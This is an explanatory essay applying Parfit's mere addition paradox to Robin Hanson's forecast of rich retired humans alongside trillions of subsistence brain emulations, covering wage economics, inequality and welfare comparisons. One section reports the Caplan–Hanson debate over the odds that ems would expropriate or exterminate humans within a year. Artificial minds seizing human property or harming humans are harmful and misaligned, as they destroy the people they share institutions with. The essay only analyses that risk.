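# Rich Retired Humans and Subsistence Emulations as a Case of Mere Addition

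## Which two worlds are being compared, and what is mere addition?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, whereas most moral comparisons hold the population fixed. Population ethicists ask whether a world improves when more people live in it, and whether a great many modest lives can outweigh a smaller number of very good ones. The British philosopher Derek Parfit used simple diagrams of imaginary populations to construct the field's best-known puzzle, the mere addition paradox. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has forecast a future that looks much like one of those diagrams.

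Hanson expects that engineers will one day scan human brains and run working copies of them in software, which he calls ems, short for emulations. Trillions of ems would do nearly all the work for pay that barely covers the cost of running them, while biological humans would retire and live well on what they own. When a critic in an online discussion pressed Hanson to compare this future with life now, he answered that nobody really faces that choice. But he said that if one imagines humanity carrying on without ems, and then imagines the ems arriving, the difference is "trillions of ems with lives worth living" on top of the billions of humans who would exist anyway, which sounded good to him.

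In the same sentence he spoke of "a similar quality of life", which could mean that the humans live about as well as they would have without ems, or that the ems live about as well as the humans. The second reading makes the case easy, since few people object to adding trillions of lives as good as the existing ones. The hard case, which resembles Parfit's puzzle, is a future in which the ems' lives are worth living but much less good than the humans'.

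In June 2016, Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason, asked Hanson on the economics site Econlib (2016) to rate several futures from 0 to 10. Hanson took 0 as the worst case and 10 as the best, and gave a 2 to humans continuing without any AI until they naturally die out and a 5 to reaching the em stage. The difference does not reflect only the value of the ems' lives, because the 5 includes the decent chance that civilization would then continue further. Hanson also insisted that he writes about ems as an expert on facts, and that his values should not affect anyone's judgment of the book.

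Hanson gave 4.9 to an em future in which biological humans go extinct within a year. Caplan responded in a second post on Econlib (2016) that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened and that an infinite population of ems would not mitigate it. Hanson replied that this horror makes sense only to people who think that consciousness or moral value depends on which atoms a creature is made of. He also protested that a drop from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge. The disagreement over atoms matters here because, if ems have no experiences, the future that Hanson describes contains some rich humans and a lot of machinery, and raises no question of population ethics. So the comparison has to start by granting Hanson that an em's life can go well or badly for the em.

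### What the forecast contains

*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) defines an em as an artificial signal-processing device that closely mimics the patterns of signals in one particular human brain. It therefore has that human's mental habits and style. Anyone with blank hardware can copy an existing em into it. The copy begins with the same memories and diverges as it has its own experiences. Ems can run at different speeds, and a kilo-em runs a thousand times as fast as a human.

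Because ems are easy to copy, Hanson expects competition to push almost all wages to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and the utilities that support it. A subsistence wage just covers the cost of keeping a worker running, and Hanson writes that ems are "poor" only in this sense. They need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness, grime or unexpected death, and they spend their leisure in spectacularly comfortable virtual realities. But they work most of the time, perhaps twelve hours per subjective day.

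In the same forecast, humans live comfortably on the margins of em society. Hanson is less sure of this part, and Caplan quotes him in another Econlib post as calling it "a reasonable hope" that ordinary humans become the retirees of the new world. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, already expected "uploads", as he then called ems, to reproduce quickly and their wages to fall while total wealth rose.

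Ems are harder to count than humans. Most ems in the forecast are temporary copies that end after a short task, and many of these tasks take a subjective hour. Hanson says that ems would see the end of such a copy as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, not as a death. Counting every copy as a separate person gives an enormous number of very short lives, while counting a copy and its original as one person gives far fewer, longer lives. Speed also complicates the count, since a kilo-em lives through a thousand subjective years while a human lives through one, and Hanson's rough guess is that the whole em era lasts a year or two by the calendar. The example below compares the two worlds as complete lists of lives, ignoring calendar time, and its 10 trillion ems are 10 trillion whole lives, however one draws the lines between them.

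### Parfit's three populations

A welfare level measures how good a whole life is for the one who lives it. Zero is the neutral level, at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one living it. A life above zero is worth living, so Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, uses "positive welfare" and "a life worth living" to mean the same thing. Nobody can measure welfare to the nearest unit. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, says in a footnote that he assumes precise differences only for convenience, and that his arguments require only that some people can be worse off than others, in ways that matter morally, by more or by less.

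That essay summarizes an argument that Parfit had made at greater length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It starts from a population called A, in which everyone is equally well off and has a life well worth living. A second population, A+, contains the same group at the same level, plus an extra group whose members are worse off but still have lives well worth living. Parfit sets the example in a past century, before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. In A the Americas are empty. In A+ people live there, less well than the people of Europe, Asia and Africa, and neither group knows of the other. In Rendall's version, in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, ten billion people live very well on one continent, and someone can populate another continent, unknown to them, with ten billion more whose lives are less good but still worth living.

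The third population, B, has as many people as A+, all at one welfare level that is lower than A's but higher than the average in A+. Parfit draws the three populations as blocks without figures, but figures make the steps easier to check. Suppose A has 10 billion people at welfare 50. A+ adds 10 billion people at 30, which makes its average 40, and B has 20 billion people at 42.

Parfit first asks whether A+ is worse than A, rather than whether it is better, because someone who sees no value in extra people as such will deny that it is better. But calling A+ worse means saying that it would have been better if the extra group had never lived, although their lives are well worth living and their existence is bad for nobody. Parfit thinks most people could not honestly say this. Some might answer that they have no view about whether extra people should exist. Parfit responds by imagining an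 extra group of innocent people being tortured, whose lives are so much worse than nothing that they would all kill themselves if they could. Everyone agrees that adding this group makes things worse, so people evidently can compare a world with an extra group to a world without it.

Parfit next compares A+ with B through a halfway case, Divided B, in which everyone lives at the level of B but the ocean still separates the two groups. A+ and Divided B contain the same number of people, so ordinary moral principles apply. In the figures above, each of the better-off people loses 8 and each of the worse-off people gains 12. Because the gains are larger than the losses and go to those who have less, people who care about the sum of benefits and people who care about equality will both prefer Divided B. To resist, one would have to hold that losses to the best-off matter more than larger gains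 to an equal number of the worst-off, a position that Parfit calls elitist and expects most people to reject. Then someone crosses the Atlantic and Divided B becomes B. Nobody's life gets better or worse, so the two are equally good.

If B is better than A+, and the extra group did not make A+ worse than A, then B cannot be worse than A. But most people who compare A and B directly think B is worse, because it has twice as many people and all of them are worse off than the people in A. Parfit's paradox is that these three beliefs cannot all be true. He distinguishes this from an ordinary clash of values, in which one weighs equality against total benefit and reaches a judgment. Here each belief is already an all-things-considered judgment, so at least one must be rejected.

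Some object that the argument is a trick, because the extra group harms nobody on arrival, yet the original group has lost out by the time B comes about. Parfit responds with a version in which nobody adds the extra group. He supposes that A+ was simply how the world once was, and that it never turned into B. It still seems that it would not have been better if the worse-off group had never existed, and that a change to B would have been an improvement.

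Parfit allows that a person may reject the claim that A+ is not worse than A because they think the inequality in A+ is bad enough to make it worse. But they must find A+ worse on its own account, and not reject the claim just because it leads to trouble, since the same could be said against each of the three beliefs. Some other philosophers keep all three judgments and deny that "better than" is transitive. This also has a drawback, because it gives up the ordinary idea that whatever is better than the better of two options is also better than the worse one.

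### From A to Z

The same steps can be repeated from B. *Population Ethics*, a survey article on how utilitarians and others judge populations of different sizes, describes how repeating them leads to a B+, then to C, and eventually to Z, an enormous population of people with lives barely worth living.

In the first round, the newcomers arrive at 60% of the existing level (30 against 50), and everyone then settles at 84% of it (42 against 50). If later rounds keep these proportions, each round doubles the population and looks as acceptable as the first, because 84% is always above the 80% average after the newcomers arrive. After two rounds there are 40 billion people at about 35. After 22 rounds there are some 42 quadrillion people at just under 1.1. Someone who accepts every round has agreed that this last world is no worse than the 10 billion people at 50.

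The mere addition argument leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. This is the claim that for any population of, say, ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there must be some much larger population whose existence would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives that are barely worth living. Anyone who holds that the greatest sum of welfare is best can reach this conclusion without mere addition. The paradox has force because it also leads people who never held that view toward the same conclusion.

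Much depends on what readers picture as a life "barely worth living." Parfit mentions two kinds of life near zero: one whose ecstasies just about make its agonies worth enduring, and one that is painless but drab. He chooses the drab kind for the people in Z, who have only muzak and potatoes. *Population Ethics* reports an argument that a life with no other goods is not worth living, and suggests that such descriptions mislead readers into treating slightly good lives as bad. By definition, a person at welfare 1 has reason to be glad to be alive.

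Parfit thought that people could never in practice face a choice between A and Z, because the world's resources are limited and many of them go into bringing each person up to the level where life begins to be worth living. He called this a merely technical obstacle and held that a moral principle should pass the test of this imagined choice anyway. Ems would shrink the obstacle. An em needs only hardware, energy and cooling, and its owner can copy it with its skills already in place, so making another life this way would take far fewer resources than supporting a human body through twenty years of upbringing.

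### The forecast as A and A+

However, the forecast resembles A+ and does not lead to Z, because the humans in it stay rich. The humans are the original group and the ems are the newcomers. *Dulling the Bite of Mere Addition*, a forum post, describes an island of plenty with 100 people, where adding one more seems good even if everyone's slice shrinks a little, and the additions continue until all have barely enough to thrive. The post calls the final state Malthusian and remarks that Hanson is famously one of the few who do not find it repugnant. But each newcomer to the island takes something from the others, while in Hanson's forecast the Malthusian part of the population grows without shrinking the humans' share of the good things, and if he is right, the humans get richer.

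Suppose the human-only world contains 10 billion humans at welfare 50, and the mixed world contains the same 10 billion humans at welfare 60, plus 10 trillion ems at welfare 1.

| World | Humans | Ems | Parfit's counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only world | 10 billion at 50 | none | A |
| Mixed world, strict version | 10 billion at 50 | 10 trillion at 1 | A+ |
| Mixed world | 10 billion at 60 | 10 trillion at 1 | A+, plus a gain for the original group |

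These numbers are illustrative, and the ems' welfare level of 1 in particular is an assumption. An em on a subsistence wage earns just enough to cover its running costs, but its life could still be far better than 1 or not worth living at all.

The strict version holds the humans at 50, so the only difference between the two worlds is that the ems exist. The main version adds the ems but also raises the humans from 50 to 60. Someone might therefore prefer its mixed world only because the humans gain, and like it just as much if unthinking machines had produced the same wealth.

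It is also the version closest to mere addition in the strict sense, which means adding people with lives worth living while affecting no one else and doing no injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* states the underlying idea that extra worthwhile lives cannot make an outcome worse. In *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, Rocché gives a more careful formulation, which he takes from Arrhenius and calls the Mere Addition Principle. Under this principle, adding people with positive wellbeing to a population without changing the wellbeing of the original people does not make the outcome worse.

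The example differs from Parfit's diagram in two ways. Parfit adds a group as large as the original one, whereas the ems outnumber the humans by a thousand to one, so humans make up about 0.1% of the mixed world. Parfit's added people also have lives *well* worth living, while the ems stand at 1, the level of the people in Z, and the example reaches that level in a single step. The Mere Addition Principle still covers the ems, since it requires only that their wellbeing be positive. But someone persuaded by Parfit's picture of decent lives across the ocean, and not by the principle, has not yet agreed to anything about lives at 1.

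The inequality between humans and ems could also be unjust, because they would share one economy, whereas the inequality in Parfit's A+ is natural and holds between groups that have never met. His phrase "other things being equal" allows for this difference, since a footnote explains that a larger population might be worse in some other way, for instance by involving injustice. The forecast also includes no equivalent of B, which would require the humans to share their wealth until everyone lived equally well.

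The ranking of the human-only world and the mixed world depends on what makes one population better than another. A totalist ranks populations by total welfare, so 100 people at welfare level 10 are as good as 200 people at level 5, to use an example from *Population Ethics*. An averagist ranks them by average welfare and prefers the 100 people. An egalitarian holds that inequality between people makes an outcome worse or a society unjust, and may also care about total welfare, average welfare or neither.

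## Why would humans be rich while ems earn only subsistence?

In the numerical example, the humans of the mixed world have welfare 60 and the ems have welfare 1. Hanson's economics gives a reason to expect a wide gap in living standards, though it does not yield those figures. He argues that once anyone can copy a worker, labor becomes cheap and the economy as a whole becomes much richer. Humans would already own most of the land, companies and machines when the ems arrived. A newly copied em would own little or nothing, and might start out in debt.

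### How copying pushes wages down

Hanson explains the fall in wages with the case of a contract lawyer who is an em. She does not care whether there are more people like her, and someone offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living. The copy could start out owing money for its own brain and body, if it earned enough to repay the loan and support itself.

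Suppose, using invented numbers, that an em's hardware, energy and cooling cost 100 a month, that the lawyer would agree to be copied if the copy earned at least 120, enough to cover those costs and its loan payments, and that contract lawyers earn 1,000. At that wage a copy easily repays its loan, so lenders keep offering loans and she keeps agreeing to be copied. But every copy competes for the same clients, so the wage falls until it is close to 120. By then there are more lawyers than before, a large fraction of them copies of her, and many of the earlier lawyers have lost their work.

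Most ems could refuse these terms without changing the result. Hanson's argument requires only a few who accept, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages high. A few willing ems can fill all the jobs by copying themselves, whereas a few humans willing to work for very little hardly affect wages, because each can fill only one job. If no em knows a trade, a copy can borrow money to learn it, so wages in that trade also fall, but later.

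Bill Woolsey, commenting on Caplan's Econlib posts, doubted the comparison with Malthus. In Malthus's world people had many children because of sexual desire, and Woolsey could not see what would make anyone want ever more ems. But in the lawyer's case nobody has to want more ems for their own sake, because the copy earns more than it costs and whoever lends the money for it gets part of the difference.

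Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage in each type of job has to cover the rent and upkeep of the hardware, an equal share of the training cost, split among all the copies that use the training, and a premium just large enough to attract a second capable em as a rival. If training a surgeon costs a million dollars, it adds only a dollar to the cost of each of a million copies. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson therefore expects most of the extra pay for talent to disappear, and employers to hire more lawyers and fewer janitors once lawyers stop being expensive.

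The same passage assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organized to avoid competing with one another. Governments could also hold wages up by restricting copying, but Hanson thinks this would take strong global coordination and a level of surveillance that is hard to manage.

Enslaving ems would add little to their owners' profits. An owner gains what a slave produces minus the slave's upkeep, and that gain nearly vanishes when free workers accept a wage close to upkeep. Slavery could make a large difference to the ems, however. Caplan argues on Econlib that owners who know exactly how productive each copy is could drive ems with threats of pain, citing Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked quickly under threat of death. Hanson answers that ems would resemble the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are not motivated by threats of pain.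 Caplan replies that those people are free to quit.

Even without slavery, the lawyer's test is only moderate evidence that an em's life is good. Her consent is relevant because she knows better than anyone what her copy will be like. But Hanson also expects lenders to seek out the few capable people with the "most extreme and pliable values", because they are most likely to repay. People selected for their willingness to live on almost any terms may agree to a life that most people would consider not worth living.

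### Where the humans' income comes from

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, sets out a small model in which wages fall while human incomes rise. Total output is

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

where L is labor, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital and A is the level of technology. The exponents α, β and γ measure how strongly output responds to each input. Labor consists of H, the humans who work, plus U, any machines that can do a human's work.

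While such machines cost too much to build, U is zero and the wage is αY/H, which rises as output per worker rises. Once they are worth building, an investor can spend the same dollar on an ordinary computer or on a machine worker, and investors will shift money between the two until both earn the same return. This ties the wage to P, the price of computers:

wage = (I − P′/P) × P

Here I is the interest rate and P′/P is the rate at which the price changes, which is negative while computers get cheaper. If both rates are constant, the bracket is constant too, and the wage falls at the same rate as computer prices.

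Hanson uses values that he calls conservative, with computer prices halving every two years. Growth then jumps from 4.3% a year to 45%, so the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Over ten years, the wage drops to 1/32 of its starting level while output grows about 90-fold. If humans keep a fixed share of the capital and their population grows by 1.5% a year, their income per person rises nearly 80-fold. Machine workers can survive on the shrinking wage because they mainly need computing, which gets cheaper at the same rate, but a human living on that wage would soon be unable to buy food.

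Much of this result depends on the fixed share, which Hanson does not assume in *The Age of Em*. In the book, the human fraction of wealth falls, but total human wealth still rises fast because the economy doubles about every month. Twelve doublings multiply wealth by 4,096, so even if humans went from owning everything to owning 1% within a year, they would end up about 41 times richer.

Caplan regards the economy doubling every month as the craziest claim in the book. He puts its chance at one in a million even if ems do arrive, because an economy growing that fast would hit one bottleneck after another, from zoning to natural resources. In his Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that people could have said the same before farming and before industry, and that some city or nation would have a strong motive to clear the obstacles. Human wealth doesn't depend on monthly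 doubling, though, since humans in the earlier model still do very well when the economy doubles every 18 months.

The two economists nearly agree on the distribution of income. After one conversation, Caplan summed up their shared view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots" in *What the Future Holds*, on his blog Bet On It. Julian Simon was an economist who held that population growth makes people richer by adding to knowledge. In their view, wages fall to subsistence for both humans and robots, but the humans own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while the robots have only their wages to live on.

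Hanson and Caplan disagree about whether ems would own anything. In his Overcoming Bias post *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson reports Caplan's view that humans would hold 100% of the wealth because ems would always remain slaves. Hanson expects humans' fraction of income to fall slowly. Humans would thus keep the largest share if ems had no rights, which bears on whether it is just for humans to live on this income.

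In his 1994 essay, Hanson argued that most people who never become uploads would get richer if two conditions hold. They need to own roughly the same mix of assets as one another, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, and a large enough part of the uploads' wages must go to repaying the loans. Most people today are far from meeting the first condition because their largest asset is their own ability to work, which copying would make nearly worthless. Hanson suggested letting people trade fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, and warned that tax laws encourage them to put too much into real estate.

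He thinks lenders could secure repayment by refusing credit to every copy of anyone who had purposely defaulted, or by lending to a whole family of copies at once, if the law allowed such contracts. Otherwise, ems would keep more of their earnings. Besides lending, humans could also get income by owning the hardware that ems rent.

Humans might have little time to prepare. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson said that the change could happen within five years once it began. He advised people to get assets or insurance beforehand instead of waiting for clear signs.

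### People who own only their labor

In that interview Hanson said that all humans must retire, though "collectively, humans are rich." Many individual humans could still be poor. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel ask who would own what once machines can do all work. They report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% owned no stocks in 2022. The bottom half of American households hold about 1% of publicly traded shares, and the wealthiest 1% hold 54%.

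Owning a house may not help much. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is among the assets least suited to benefit from automation, because it doesn't help produce computers, robots or energy. Its location is also worth less when nobody has to live near a job. They note that the price of a median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might become valuable if people wanted to cover it with solar panels.

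People with nothing to sell but their labor would therefore be destitute unless someone supported them or paid for human company. Hanson's growth model allows for services that only humans can provide, such as the status of having a real person wait on you. If human labor kept a 5% share of output this way, human wages would rise with the economy, which would then double every 27 months instead of 18. People without such work might live on support from family, charity, insurance or taxes on the ems' output. Some might hope to become ems, but Hanson warned in 1994 that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all the jobs.

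In the example, every human gains, going from 50 to 60. If a quarter of the 10 billion humans instead owned nothing and ended up at welfare 0, while the rest reached 80, the average would still be 60. But the ems' arrival would then leave 2.5 billion existing people much worse off than in the human-only world.

Trammell and Patel expect inequality to go well beyond what any country has recorded. Today capital and labor depend on each other. When the rich accumulate more capital, each additional unit earns less and wages rise, which has helped to keep capital's share of income between 20% and 40% in developed countries. Once robots can replace workers, more capital no longer has these effects, and capital's share rises toward 100%. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for American incomes and 0.75 for American wealth.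 If everyone held the same mix of assets, income inequality would climb to about the level of wealth inequality. Because people hold different mixes, Trammell and Patel think it could go higher, to a figure like 0.95. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also suffer, because they have been catching up by putting underused labor to better use.

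In Hanson's forecast, by contrast, wages take a growing share of world income. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a wage. Trammell and Patel treat robots as property, so whatever a robot earns is capital income. Hanson treats ems as paid workers who spend most of their pay on hardware and utilities, and the rent on the hardware goes to its owners. Either way, someone who owns no machines gets little of this income.

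Matthew Barnett makes a similar forecast for human wages, with a different argument, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He considers software that can replace workers in every task and can be copied as fast as factories build computers. His main argument concerns land and energy, which investment cannot expand. With a fixed amount of land, doubling both labor and capital less than doubles output, so wages fall as the economy grows. If output rose by only 9% for every 10% increase in both, a thousandfold increase in both would cut the wage by about half. Better technology can more than offset this effect, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years, but he argues that innovation must eventually reach physical limits.

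In an economy without machine workers, wages cannot stay below what keeps a human alive, because hungry workers die and the labor supply shrinks. With machine workers, wages can fall to the cost of the energy a machine needs. Barnett guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He is still broadly optimistic about human welfare, since people could live on investments, public welfare and charity.

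### Would humans keep what they own?

The argument so far assumes that the people who own capital at the start will keep owning most of it. Beren, an AI researcher and blogger, disputes this by citing the history of the European aristocracy. When the Industrial Revolution began, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics, at a time when factories and railways needed huge investments. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players at best, in many countries without any violence.

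Landowners lost out partly because the most valuable capital changed from farmland to factories. They could in principle have sold land and invested in every new industry, but new firms produced most of the growth, and outsiders find it hard to invest in firms that barely exist yet. Founders also knew more about their businesses than investors did, so investors could not charge them the full value of the money. Beren expects AI workers to gain in the same way, then save and reinvest. He points out that even if only 1% of value goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically. At that rate it would halve in about 69 rounds, and he thinks newcomers would probably get more than half of the value in each round.

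However, humans' share of the economy can shrink without making them poorer. Suppose the economy doubles each round, existing owners keep their capital, and half of the new wealth that would have come to them goes to newcomers instead. Their wealth then grows by 50% a round while their share drops by a quarter. After ten rounds they own less than 6% of the economy and are about 58 times richer. Beren expects humans to live much better than they do now even as their share heads toward zero. His argument is mainly about power, and Hanson had already told readers in 1994 to get used to "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage." Humans do become poorer if their old capital loses value faster than they gain new capital, and the aristocrats' farmland is a warning about that.

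Humans would be a shrinking minority that owned a great deal and did no work, so staying rich would also depend on ems respecting their property. Hanson's reasonable hope is that ems would be reluctant to rob or kill humans if both relied on the same legal, financial and political systems and kept many social ties. Caplan objected that ems would live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he wrote, the chance per human year would be around 40%.

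The arithmetic works if about 100 generations of ems pass in a year. The chance that all of them leave humans alone is then 0.995^100, or about 0.6. If a generation is 25 years, ems would have to live through 2,500 years in one calendar year. A typical em in Hanson's book lives through only 1,000, or 40 generations, which makes the risk about 18% in the first year and 33% over two years.

The 0.5% figure is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.05% per generation, the risk over 100 generations is only about 5%. The calculation also treats each generation's risk as independent, although a legal system that has lasted 50 generations might be sturdier than a new one. Caplan expects the opposite, arguing in another Econlib post (2016) that within a few generations ems would have a separate identity and social network, which are the usual preconditions for ugly and even genocidal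 conflict.

Hanson replied that Caplan had misread him as offering more reassurance than he could. He wrote that a reasonable hope is different from telling people not to worry, and that he could say little about what would happen after the em era, which lasts a year or two. Caplan answered that this did not affect the argument, which implied that ems were likely to wipe out biological humans one year into the era. That overstates his own figure of 40% for one year, which is less than an even chance, though it rises to 64% after two years. The figure is also for expropriation, and ems could take the humans' property without killing them, although humans with no property or wages might not survive for long.

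According to Caplan's account on Econlib (2016), Hanson said in their October 2016 debate that there was a 30% chance ems would exterminate humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented below the post that he had meant at most 30%. Even as an upper limit, 30% is a large risk for a scenario in which humans are expected to retire comfortably.

His case for a lower risk goes back to 1994, when he asked what would happen if short people revolted one night and killed all the tall people. He argued that many groups could seize power by force if they could coordinate, but that they rarely do because the next group might turn on them and because they have friends among their victims. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he advised against banishing uploads to remote places, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property.

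In the introduction to *The Age of Em*, Hanson places the humans far from the em cities, and the difference in speed separates them further. To an em running at a thousand times human speed, a ten-minute phone call with a human would seem to last about a week. Humans and ems would find it hard to keep up the kind of friendships that protect tall people from short people.

But Hanson also points to ems in nearly the same position as the humans. Ems lose flexibility as they age and eventually retire to much slower speeds, and they too would own property while others worked. He suggests that the institutions that the strong use to keep peace among themselves may also protect the weak. A working em who expects to retire has a reason to want courts that respect the property of slow people, even if it doesn't care about humans.

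Slower growth would give the ems more time to change their minds. If the economy doubles every month, humans with a fixed share of it become 1,000 times richer in about ten months, and Caplan's numbers imply a risk of about a third that they lose their property in that time. If it doubles every 18 months, the same gain takes 15 years and 1,500 generations of ems, and humans would have less than one chance in a thousand of keeping their property throughout. If Caplan is right about both growth and conflict, humans have little chance of getting very rich before they lose their property.

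### Would ems arrive before other kinds of AI?

Hanson's forecast depends on ems being the first cheap human-level AI. In the book he guesses that ems will arrive within roughly a century, when other AI will still be less than halfway to human-level abilities. Ems need cheap enough computers, detailed enough brain scans and good enough models of how each type of brain cell behaves, and any of the three could be the last to arrive. Caplan said he could believe in a 1% chance of ems emerging within a century.

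Brain emulation is still far from the human scale. In 2024 neuroscientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has some 86 billion. A wiring map also does not show how each cell responds to its inputs, which is the part of the problem Hanson most wants to speed up. Engineers built the AI systems now in wide use by training software on data rather than scanning brains, and those systems have improved much faster than Hanson assumed. Some other kind of human-level AI now looks more likely to come first.

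The date of full automation is also uncertain. Trammell and Patel cite a survey by Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The researchers' median date for machines that could automate all human work was just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058.

The economic argument would still hold if other AI arrived before ems. Barnett, Trammell and Patel's forecasts don't depend on brain scans, because any worker that factories can cheaply make more of would push wages down. The moral comparison depends more on ems, since we would have less reason to think that software not copied from a human brain has experiences at all.

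Hanson expects "many billions (and perhaps trillions)" of ems at one time, packed into a few hot, dense cities. The 10 trillion in the example counts whole lives, so fewer ems than that could be alive at once. A trillion ems running at a thousand times human speed would live through a quadrillion subjective years in one calendar year, or about 12.5 trillion lives of 80 years each. A hundred billion ems would live through about 1.25 trillion such lives in the same year.

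## Is adding the ems really a mere addition?

In Parfit's A+, the extra people have lives well worth living, their existence is bad for nobody, and their lower position does not come from social injustice. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) defines mere addition more strictly, requiring that the newcomers have positive welfare and leave the welfare of the original people unchanged. Newcomers who make everyone else richer can fit Parfit's description but not Huemer's, because their existence is bad for nobody but does change other people's welfare.

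Adding the ems could still be a mere addition even though they would share an economy with humans. In another version of Parfit's argument, both groups live in one society, and the extra people are worse off only because they have an incurable handicap, such as deafness. Parfit finds it just as hard to believe that these people should never have existed. So contact between the groups doesn't undermine the argument unless they deal with each other on unjust terms.

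### Are the added lives worth living?

The ems' lives are worth living by assumption, since the example sets their welfare at 1, and the contract lawyer's consent to copying somewhat supports this. But mere addition requires every added life to be above zero, and some ems would never get to consent. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload might secretly make millions more and torture them to force them to work. If a million of the 10 trillion ems lived like that, the forecast would add a million terrible lives along with the trillions of good ones.

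Huemer argues that a mixture of this kind can still be acceptable. He thinks it would be good, or at least not bad, to create a million people at welfare 10 and one person at −10. If it were bad, he says, it would also be bad for humanity to continue, since unhappy people make up more than a millionth of every generation. But his unhappy person is only slightly unhappy, so people who accept his example may still deny that any number of ems at welfare 1 could make up for one tortured slave.

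Huemer also points out that we could easily mistake a life at −1 for a life at 2, because judging a life means weighing goods and bads of very different kinds. He uses this to explain why people recoil from worlds full of slightly good lives. Forecasters could misjudge the ems' lives in either direction for the same reason, and one who puts them at 1 could be wrong by enough to make all 10 trillion lives bad.

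### Adding people while everyone else gains

The forecast clearly breaks the condition that the newcomers leave everyone else's welfare unchanged. Humans who own capital benefit from the ems' arrival, going from 50 to 60 in the example. This gain seems to make the addition easier to accept, and philosophers have a separate principle for such cases. Under Arrhenius's version, Dominance Addition, adding lives with positive welfare while also raising the welfare of everyone in the original population makes the population better, other things being equal. Huemer's version is the Benign Addition Principle. He compares a million people at welfare 100 with a world where the same million are at 101 and another 99 million are at 1. This second world is closer to the mixed world than Parfit's A+ is, because the newcomers live at 1 and greatly outnumber the original group.

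Arrhenius describes Dominance Addition as logically weaker than the Mere Addition Principle and more compelling, even though its verdict is "better" and that of the Mere Addition Principle is only "not worse". It applies to fewer cases, and someone who accepts mere addition can usually reach it in two steps. Raising the 10 billion humans from 50 to 60 without adding anyone is better for all of them. Adding 10 trillion ems at 1 without affecting the humans then doesn't make the world worse. The mixed world therefore comes out better than the original human-only world.

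The two steps work only if we can always rank the worlds. Parfit thought A+ might be neither better than A, worse than A, nor equally good. If two worlds are only roughly comparable in this way, the two steps together may not be an improvement. Huemer says in a footnote that he lets the original people gain partly to avoid this difficulty.

His own argument relies on what he calls the Modal Pareto Principle, not on mere addition. Under this principle, one world is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would prefer it out of rational self-interest. The humans would prefer the mixed world because they live at 60 there instead of 50. The ems would also prefer it because they would rather live at 1 than not exist. The principle therefore implies that the mixed world is better than the human-only world.

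Some philosophers, such as Jan Narveson, doubt that we should count the welfare of people who exist in only one of the worlds. Huemer replies that the dispute makes no difference here. The mixed world is better for the humans whether or not we count the ems, and if we do count them, it is better for them too. In a mere addition, by contrast, the original people are equally well off in both worlds, so someone who leaves out the newcomers can say that the two worlds are equally good. Dominance Addition is therefore harder to reject. Anyone who thinks the mixed world is worse has to appeal to something other than the interests of the people in it.

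An egalitarian may object to mere addition on the obvious ground that, as Arrhenius notes, it can bring great inequality into a perfectly equal population. The egalitarian can make the same objection to Dominance Addition, but must then also weigh the inequality against the original people's gains.

Parfit constructed a second paradox with this kind of addition, comparing two possible states of the far future. In one, humans have colonized a single distant planet. In the other, which he calls Alpha, they have colonized thousands. Everyone who lives in the smaller future would also live in Alpha and be better off there, at level 105. Alpha also contains a great many other groups at level 45, who would never have lived in the smaller future. The better-off cannot help them because travel across the galaxy is too difficult. Parfit finds it very hard to believe that the smaller future would not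 have been worse than Alpha.

One reply is that the worst-off people in Alpha are worse off than the worst-off people in the smaller future, and that the condition of the worst-off matters most. Parfit answers that we do nothing for a worst-off group by preventing it from existing. Otherwise it might be best if only the Norwegians, as the best-off nation, had children from now on. The same applies to the ems. The lowest welfare in the human-only world is 50 rather than 1 because the ems don't exist there, and nobody gains from their absence.

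Parfit's treatment of inequality applies less well to the ems. He argues that Alpha is no more unequal, all things considered, than the smaller future, where half the people are better off than the other half. In Alpha, almost everyone lives at the same level and less than one percent live above it. The mixed world is similar, since humans are about 0.1% of it. But Parfit starts from a world that is already unequal, whereas everyone in the human-only world lives at 50. An egalitarian can therefore accept his argument about Alpha and still hold that the ems' arrival creates an inequality where there was none. More useful here is Parfit's fallback argument that even if Alpha's inequality is worse, it would have mattered more that everyone who existed was worse off.

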